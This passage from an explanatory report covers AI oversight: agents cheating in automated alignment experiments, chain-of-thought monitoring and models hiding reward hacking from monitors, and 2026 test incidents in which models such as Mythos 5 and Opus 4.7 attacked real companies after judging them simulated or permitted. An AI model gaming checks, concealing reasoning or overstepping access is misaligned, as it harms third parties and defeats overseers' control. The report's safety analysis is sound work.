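The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They worked for a combined 800 hours and could submit unlimited attempts to the program that scored them, which made it easier to find a method that suited that particular test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports fairer tests of the agents' best method. It recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where it was still twice as good as the human baseline. But when Anthropic tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

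The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the weak supervisor. On the coding task, an agent ran the code to find out whether it worked. The researchers noticed these tricks and disqualified the results. They could detect the cheating because the methods were still simple enough to read, but Anthropic warns that future methods may not be.

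In August 2026 Anthropic reported a broader test, in which Claude looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, out of a model. It found fixes for all ten that didn't reduce the model's other abilities. For deception, its methods closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for ideas from experienced human researchers. The fixes also worked on models over four times larger and in simulated conversations that Claude had not used to develop them. This is better evidence than the first study provided that the agents' ideas can transfer. However, the results show less deception in tests, and somebody still has to judge what that implies about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

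### Whether people can evaluate AI's alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. If AI does most of this research, people have to decide whether to trust the results, which is the weak-judge problem with much higher stakes. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that there is a real chance of automating it safely, though he also considers failure plausible.

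Carlsmith starts with a more modest goal, an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts, which could then help with more capable systems. At this stage, people would only have to evaluate the kind of work they already evaluate from colleagues, rather than superhuman work.

Human judges could evaluate the work itself, with help from other AI systems, or the process that produced it. To evaluate the process, they could, for example, study how the AI behaves on tasks that are easy to check and use this to predict how it will behave on harder ones. Carlsmith thinks evidence about the process becomes more important as the work becomes harder to judge.

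Carlsmith's argument centers on the difference between empirical and conceptual research. Much alignment research consists of experiments, and people have a good record of evaluating experimental science because predictions based on bad ideas fail. Conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers matter or whether the evidence shows that a system is safe, can't be tested this way. People think and argue about it, and often still disagree. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. He expects companies to work hard on evaluation anyway, because they need it to automate medicine and other sciences.

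He acknowledges several weaknesses. People usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, but they may lack this evidence about an AI. Experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Much of his argument also assumes that the AI isn't *scheming*, meaning secretly working towards its own goals, a possibility he treats separately.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, also assume that the AI isn't scheming, and argue that the plan could still fail catastrophically. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes Irving, who proposed debate. Their main worry is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI is to be safe to use. Researchers can't test this directly, because that would mean giving a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm.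 They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it proves.

People make systematic mistakes in judgements like these, and Bowkis and colleagues think AI will make the mistakes harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Even an experiment that seems routine therefore includes decisions that affect what it proves.

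Their most original argument is about how to combine evidence. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, and each would miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and makes every study miss the danger, the true figure is at least 5%. Copies of one AI are likely to share assumptions, much as a fault in Waymo's software affects its whole fleet. Even if all ten studies were done competently, the estimated chance of missing the danger could be too low by a factor of thousands.

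Debate doesn't solve this, in their view, because it breaks a claim into a chain of logical steps and has the judge assess one of them. A safety assessment consists of many uncertain, overlapping pieces of evidence, and there is no existing method for combining them. Scientists normally correct such errors over time, but here they might do so only after somebody has released a dangerous AI.

Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that AI can do useful experiments. They disagree mainly about how much difficult judgement people need before the experiments start to help. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first trustworthy AI researcher will require much more of the experimental work that people already know how to evaluate, but no major conceptual advance. Bowkis and colleagues reply that deciding whether that first researcher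 is trustworthy already requires the kind of judgement that people get wrong.

Anthropic's experiments support Carlsmith about research with a clear score. AI agents made rapid progress on a problem in oversight itself, and people caught them cheating, though they may have missed some cases. But no experiment has yet tested the step that worries Bowkis and colleagues, which is getting from many good results to a sound judgement about safety. As a start, they suggest having an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers to see whether reviewers with AI assistance can find them. They also suggest giving non-experts finished research problems whose results the AI hasn't seen, and measuring how often they reach the right conclusion with the AI's help.

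## Reading a model's written reasoning

People who can't judge a model's answer may still be able to read how the model arrived at it. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second language model reads this text and flags anything suspicious, so the developer can block the action or look more closely. Boredom doesn't affect the monitor as it would a person, and the monitor may detect a plan before the first model carries it out, but this depends on what the first model happens to write.

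### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. For each piece, information passes through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how much the model can work out in one go. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the written reasoning to a scratchpad for doing a hard sum. The model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there.

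Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base a safety argument on models' written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper has about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They point out that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text. A task with a long enough series of steps therefore forces the model to write some of them down. Since models learn from human writing, people can usually understand the result. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning without needing to, which helps a monitor but is less dependable.

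The argument works best for harms that take careful planning, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer without anyone noticing. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning. An agent with access to a company's database needs very little reasoning to delete it.

The method has already been useful. Models that exploited flaws in their training, or followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page, often wrote that they were doing so, in words as plain as "Let's hack". In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), a policy expert says that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. OpenAI believes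 its monitoring system would probably have caught the activity, but it wasn't running at the time.

### When the text is a poor guide

A chain of thought can be readable and still not describe what produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Writing may help the model compute the answer even though the words don't describe the computation. Or the words may carry a meaning that an ordinary reader would miss.

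Researchers have a different test for each problem. They can add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They can alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or reword the reasoning and check whether the model does worse. No single test detects all three problems, so a good score on one test gives limited reassurance.

How well monitors work also depends on the kind of task. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites MonitorBench, a benchmark in which monitors did worse when a planted hint mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the steps leading to it. This fits the argument from necessity, because a model can use a hint about the final answer without any intermediate steps to write down.

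Korbak and colleagues reply that a model's written reasoning can be worth reading even if it is incomplete. That seems right, since a written plan to cheat is good reason to stop the model. But innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the model is safe, particularly on tasks it could do without writing anything.

### Penalising what the model writes

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when developers penalise a model in training after a monitor finds it planning to cheat. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports that training a model against a monitor produced reasoning that evaded the monitor. Davies and Bearman conclude that such penalties push models to hide bad intentions instead of changing the behaviour. Training favours any change that avoids the penalty, and leaving a sentence out of the reasoning may be easier than giving up a shortcut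 that earns reward.

Google later made this mistake by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed that a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a higher score) had been acting on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The figures come from a small training run that was not used in any released model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

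During that run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who saw only the drop in hacking terms would have thought the penalty was working, because a model that stopped cheating would also stop writing about it.

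Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model doesn't mention quadruples, while the number it does mention falls by only a tenth. The 61% fall is measured in words, so the model was probably also writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. A monitor that searched for suspicious terms would have been badly misled, while one that understood the whole text might have been less affected.

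In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. It doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts, since a model can learn to take more shortcuts from ordinary training.

Google found the problem because it could also check the solutions for shortcuts. If it had checked only the reasoning, it would have seen an apparent improvement. Tesla's attention reminders had a similar flaw, since the number of escalated warnings fell while drivers spent more time looking away.

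### How well monitors detect misbehaviour

A monitor that flags everything catches all misbehaviour but is useless, so OpenAI scores monitors by multiplying the share of misbehaviour they catch by the share of good behaviour they don't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and leaves 80% of good behaviour unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flagging everything scores zero, and flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

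A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 tasks involve misbehaviour, the monitor in this example catches 90 of them and wrongly flags almost 20,000 others. No human could investigate that many, but Korbak and colleagues note that false alarms matter less when the developer can easily have the model try again.

Early results were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and more reinforcement learning made little difference at the scale OpenAI tested. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control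 over what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes deliberate concealment harder.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reversed much of this. Its model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a finding that monitors that could see both reasoning and actions did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter output alone doesn't explain the decrease. Gizmodo reports that, in one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

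The three leading developers now report somewhat different pictures, which Davies and Bearman compiled up to October 2026.

| Developer | The model's control over its written reasoning | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra has substantially more than GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra can do many more tasks with no written reasoning |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more than Mythos Preview, with the most effective prompt | Unfaithful reasoning persists across models but is less common in more powerful ones |
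| Google | Gemini 4 Argon has no more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for length | Argon is harder to monitor than past models, but its reasoning is still legible and informative |

Google's first result is less reassuring than it looks. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't yet exist. The developers use different tests, so the rows can't be used to rank the three companies.

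A model that can control its written reasoning may never use that ability to conceal anything. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors mostly in tests that instructed it to. OpenAI also saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the danger may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A better-behaved model could therefore be safer even with a weaker monitor. But OpenAI's evidence of better behaviour also comes from tests, which models can sometimes recognise.

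### Whether better models are harder to monitor

Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports an OpenAI team's study of possible causes of the decline in monitorability. The team measured how much a model can do without writing its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training could do more without writing their reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The team calls these two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

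The newer result complicates OpenAI's earlier finding about reinforcement learning. The two don't strictly conflict, because a model can gain control over its reasoning without using it in a way that defeats the monitor. But the newer result makes it risky to assume that more training will remain harmless.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also found that models with a better base (the model before further training) consistently do more without written reasoning. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so such a correlation can't isolate the cause. But the explanation is plausible, since a person who is better at arithmetic also needs to write down fewer steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports from its own tests of unreleased models that several of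 the properties monitoring depends on are weakening. It matters that this comes from outside the companies.

Architecture is the most disputed cause. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes information through some of its layers repeatedly before writing anything. This saves computing power but lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The later study partly supports him. It found that better base models also make monitoring harder, but that some architectural changes contribute.

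Several of the critics Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and take it much further. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had asked developers, in the 2025 paper he co-wrote, to report how monitorable their models were. OpenAI followed that recommendation and reported the decline, but it still released the model.

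The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. This stage uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. They tested it on three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, by compressing the reasoning, training against a monitor, or training further on specially written documents. Monitoring improved in all three, and the extra training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that nobody had degraded.

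This is the most hopeful result so far, and it suggests that training on the reasoning isn't always harmful. But text can help explain an answer and still leave out the motive for it. A method that repairs deliberate damage may also help less with a model that can solve the task without writing.

### What developers would have to preserve

For monitoring of written reasoning to keep working at higher levels of autonomy, dangerous tasks would have to remain too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. That depends partly on the architecture developers choose, and a readable design is costly if a competitor's less readable one is cheaper to run. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model, and return to an earlier version if monitorability falls during training. They would accept a small loss of monitorability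 in exchange for a large gain in alignment.

Developers would also have to avoid rewarding or penalizing particular content in the reasoning, and check that the training software follows this rule, since Google's error shows that a policy isn't enough. Indirect pressure is harder to remove. The same parts of the model produce both its reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to please people can change the reasoning too. Showing the reasoning to users might help them report problems, but it could also create pressure to make the text look harmless. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show it.

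Outsiders need access to the full reasoning and relevant details of the architecture to check any of this. Davies and Bearman recommend giving that access to qualified evaluators, since public access could help competitors copy the model. They also want developers to report how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how much misbehaviour the monitor misses, and how much better the monitor performs with the reasoning than with actions alone. The last comparison could show that the tool is no longer worth using, either because the reasoning has become uninformative or because monitoring actions alone now works better than it did. Each of these measures has appeared in at least one developer's reports, but no developer has published them all.

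Disclosure might help companies that would each preserve readable reasoning if they knew their competitors were doing the same. Astra's release suggests that bad publicity alone won't deter a company. If better base models inevitably do more reasoning without writing it down, careful training can only slow the loss of readable reasoning, so developers will need another way to detect misbehaviour that no longer appears in the text.

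## Test environments: Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Developers can also learn about a model by giving it a dangerous task and watching what it does. They do this in a test environment, a set of computers where the model can act freely because nothing it does should reach the outside world. A common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. The results help the developer decide which safeguards the model needs before release. To measure the model's full ability, testers switch off safeguards that the released version would have.

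Isolation then has to provide most of the protection. It works only if testers have closed every route out of the test environment and the model can't open a new one. The results are of little use unless the model acts as it would outside the test, which depends on where it thinks it is. If isolation fails, the model has to recognize that its targets are real and stop. This is harder in a realistic test, because a convincing fictional company looks much like a real one.

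### Four tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

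In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of the four incidents. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. A misconfiguration had left internet access open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model made of the real systems | How the run ended |
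|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Part of the exercise | It ran out of its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Real, but a permitted target | It lost access after downloading user data and deleting an account |
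| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the internet early and made a plan that depended on it | Simulated | Time ran out, after 15 outside systems had installed malicious software it published |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | A replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The public software library's security system removed the malicious package within an hour, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions.

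### How the models read the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's researchers later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

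The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. When told explicitly that it was on the public internet, it did not publish by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish.

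Opus 4.7 responded instead to information about what was permitted. It had already identified the company as real, so further proof made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Stronger evidence that the target was real would therefore have helped little with either model, and a clear statement of what was permitted would have helped more.

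The internal research model probably stopped by luck. When the researchers replayed its last stage, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when they let it abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times.

Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. A reminder to stay within the exercise made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. If this happens in ordinary work too, an agent that works alone for longer needs more than good opening instructions. However, the replays started near points where the model was taking harmful actions, so instructions may normally fade more slowly than these results suggest.

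Anthropic's judgement became harsher as it learned more. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuing its task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal what they did.

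Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal the problem. They had never combined an impossible task with mixed evidence about what was real. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises that taught it to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks it was a mistake to drop the exercises.

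### A configuration mistake, or a safeguard for weaker models

One explanation for the incidents is that the test environments were not isolated as intended. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. The models didn't need to defeat the isolation, and they used only basic methods against the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since all four incidents involved the same testing company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the overlap in company names to a human oversight and says that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents.

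The other explanation is that the arrangement was safe only for weaker models. A model that gives up after a few minutes, or can't break into anything, does no harm when somebody leaves internet access on. Two other cases support this explanation better than Anthropic's own. In one, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so correct settings would not have contained them.

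In the other case, the testers had provided internet access on purpose, and no configuration mistake was involved. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, and attributes 17 of the 19 recorded actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Poor instructions may have been involved, because AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes.

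AISI's rate was about 8%, compared with about one in 23,500 in the runs Anthropic first reviewed. The tasks differed, but the gap suggests that the difficulty of getting online was preventing far more harm than the models' restraint.

If greater ability alone were to blame, each new model should behave worse. Anthropic tested this by recreating the conditions in simulations:

| Model, older to newer | Took a severely harmful action in a broken exercise | Tried to leave its test environment in other work |
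|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly, and its successor behaved much better. The absolute rates of bad behaviour are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it. Still, the pattern suggests that training affects a model's willingness to do harm at least as much as its ability does.

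The misconfiguration seems to explain how the models got online, while their persistence and skill seem to explain why an ordinary mistake did so much damage. Isolation can still work for more autonomous systems, but it has to be much closer to perfect, and testers can no longer rely on it alone. Irregular itself warns that existing safeguards may not be enough for stronger models.

### Meta and Google

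Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model Muse Spark internet access. Meta promised a full retrospective. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from OpenAI's case.

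Google confirmed three incidents on 18 September, all from tests that Irregular had run in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems while looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The model stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google said there was no damage and did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. Google may be right, but Anthropic took a similar view before it replayed its own incidents, and one of its models also stopped by itself, which later looked like luck.

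Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, criticised Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for not monitoring their models in real time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Irregular's account shows why monitoring is difficult. Nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack, so ordinary monitors flag legitimate actions too. The incidents also happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 simulations would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing an incident.

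### What changed afterwards

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and added a monitor that blocks an attempt to escape, ends the run and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards now have to follow several rules:

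- Tests run without internet access by default, and testers verify this before each one.
- Testers first have the model look for ways out, under close supervision, and check that the exercise can be solved.
- Instructions state what is off limits, and do so as a command ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment.
- A monitor watches each run and stops it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

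These rules address the causes well. If the isolation fails, a command still applies, but a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fictional. Checking that an exercise can be solved would have removed a common reason for the models to look elsewhere.

Anthropic says the new blocking monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents, though its designers already knew what behaviour to look for. Another monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

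Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. Irregular promised more manual review, better log monitoring and repeated checks that fictional names don't match real ones. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* points out that Irregular gave few details of what it had already fixed. Irregular still wants controlled internet access in some tests, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate the danger. AISI's experience suggests that such tests need strict limits on what the model may access.

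The European Commission also responded, asking Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to an October report in The Next Web that cited Euronews. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act would not cover some of a model's most dangerous tests, though it would cover the model after release.

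### When a model recognises the test

Even a perfectly isolated test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, raised this problem in March in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment.

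The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of the runs it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 of 100 tests, the developer will see one harmful run and estimate the rate at 1%. Excluding all 80 would give the correct rate of 5%, but if the developer could identify and exclude only 40, the estimate would be one in 60, or 1.7%, which is still far too low.

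Anthropic's simulations showed the opposite effect. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had written that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took whoever it encountered for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do harm even when they reached that conclusion. The simulations may overstate the danger in real use, since the models were right that nothing was real. But a model willing to do harm in a simulation becomes dangerous when it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

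Training may encourage that mistake, because many training environments are simulations. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the setting was simulated.

Models can recognise a test without writing that down, so it is hard to measure how often they do. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, 44 (19%) carried an internal signal that the environment was real. The translations can contain made-up content, so Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when researchers told it that the operators wouldn't read its answer (27% of answers) than when it answered ordinary follow-up questions (13%).

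Developers can try to make tests more realistic, but that is difficult when a language model writes the messages that are meant to come from people. They can also change the evidence in a test and compare the results, as Anthropic did in its replays. This shows whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks is real, even if nobody can tell what it thought in the original run. Monitoring real work avoids artificial settings, and Anthropic now does this for nearly all its internal use of agents. However, monitoring finds harmful behaviour only after the model has had the chance to do real damage.

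METR is investigating the four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic is adding tests with impossible tasks and runs of thousands of turns. It is also training models to stop when a task can't be done properly, which would help whether or not a model detects it is being tested.

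## How far the comparison between cars and AI agents holds

Unlike a self-driving car, a language model may behave differently when engineers are watching it. This and other differences could make evidence about cars a poor guide to AI agents. Some of these differences also affect how people should decide when an agent is ready for more autonomy.

### What cars and language models have in common

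In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, argued that self-driving software and language models should fail in similar ways because both make statistical guesses from past examples. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. The car's software had predicted the bus's position from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data that located it correctly. Anthropic's Mythos 5 later made a comparable error when it concluded that the internet was simulated and discounted the evidence that it was real.

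Cummings also argued that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it can stay hidden longer. The misconfiguration that left Anthropic's models connected to the internet was such an error. Well before Waymo's cars blocked streets in the San Francisco blackout, she warned that cars that stop when unsure can do this.

Other parts of her article are out of date. She wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a car can kill you, but agents can now break into companies' computers. She put self-driving cars' rate of rear-end collisions at about twice that of human drivers, but Waymo's rate of rear-end collisions with injuries is now about half that of human drivers. Even if cars and agents fail for similar reasons, the same oversight may not work for both. Almost anyone watching the road could have seen the bus, but few people could spot a wrong assumption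 in an agent's thousandth command.

### One task or thousands

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that driving had shaped his expectations for AI in general. He recalled thinking the technology was very close after a perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014. He described what followed as a "march of nines", in which 90% reliability is the first nine, 99% is the second, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

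The same arithmetic applies to an agent that works through many steps without a check, if each step succeeds or fails independently and any error ruins the task.

| Success rate per step | Completes 10 steps | Completes 100 steps | Completes 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost never |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that works ten times as long between checks needs roughly another nine of reliability at each step (99.9% instead of 99%, for example) to fail as rarely as before. Real agents do better because they can notice and correct some of their own mistakes. But the table shows why a good record on short tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will perform on long ones, even if the agent stays the same.

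Karpathy also pointed out that driving is only one of thousands of things people do. A car company can add one city at a time and test its cars in each, while a general-purpose agent can move from spreadsheets to server maintenance in an afternoon. Even in driving, school buses with flashing lights and a citywide power cut exposed faults that had not shown up in millions of miles of ordinary driving.

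Patel replied that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have, so moving an agent to a new kind of work may be more like taking a finished car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that ability carries over without further work. He had a low opinion of the coding agents of the time, which he compared to schoolchildren. Developments since then have supported Patel's view, with agents running their own experiments in alignment research within a year. But general ability helps an agent do unfamiliar work more than it helps a person supervise it. Developers can make an agent's situation more like a self-driving car's by restricting it to a few tools and tasks, but this also makes the agent less useful.

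### How quickly autonomy arrives

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan argues that adoption limits the speed of innovation because AI now has to learn by doing, and he gives self-driving as an example. If this is right, people will have years of experience with each level of autonomy before the next one arrives, and can learn from it as they did with cars.

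*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, accepts that adoption is slow where safety matters but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using this to understate AI's impact. The comparison with cars is weaker for oversight, because a user can switch off a coding agent's approval prompts in seconds, while a carmaker has to build and sell a new car, or at least persuade a driver to trust an update. Some of the most dangerous autonomy also comes before adoption. One of the models that entered a real organisation's systems during Anthropic's tests was an internal research model that no customer had used.

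Slow adoption therefore protects hospitals and power companies better than it protects the outside world from an AI company's own experiments.

### Systems that respond to being watched

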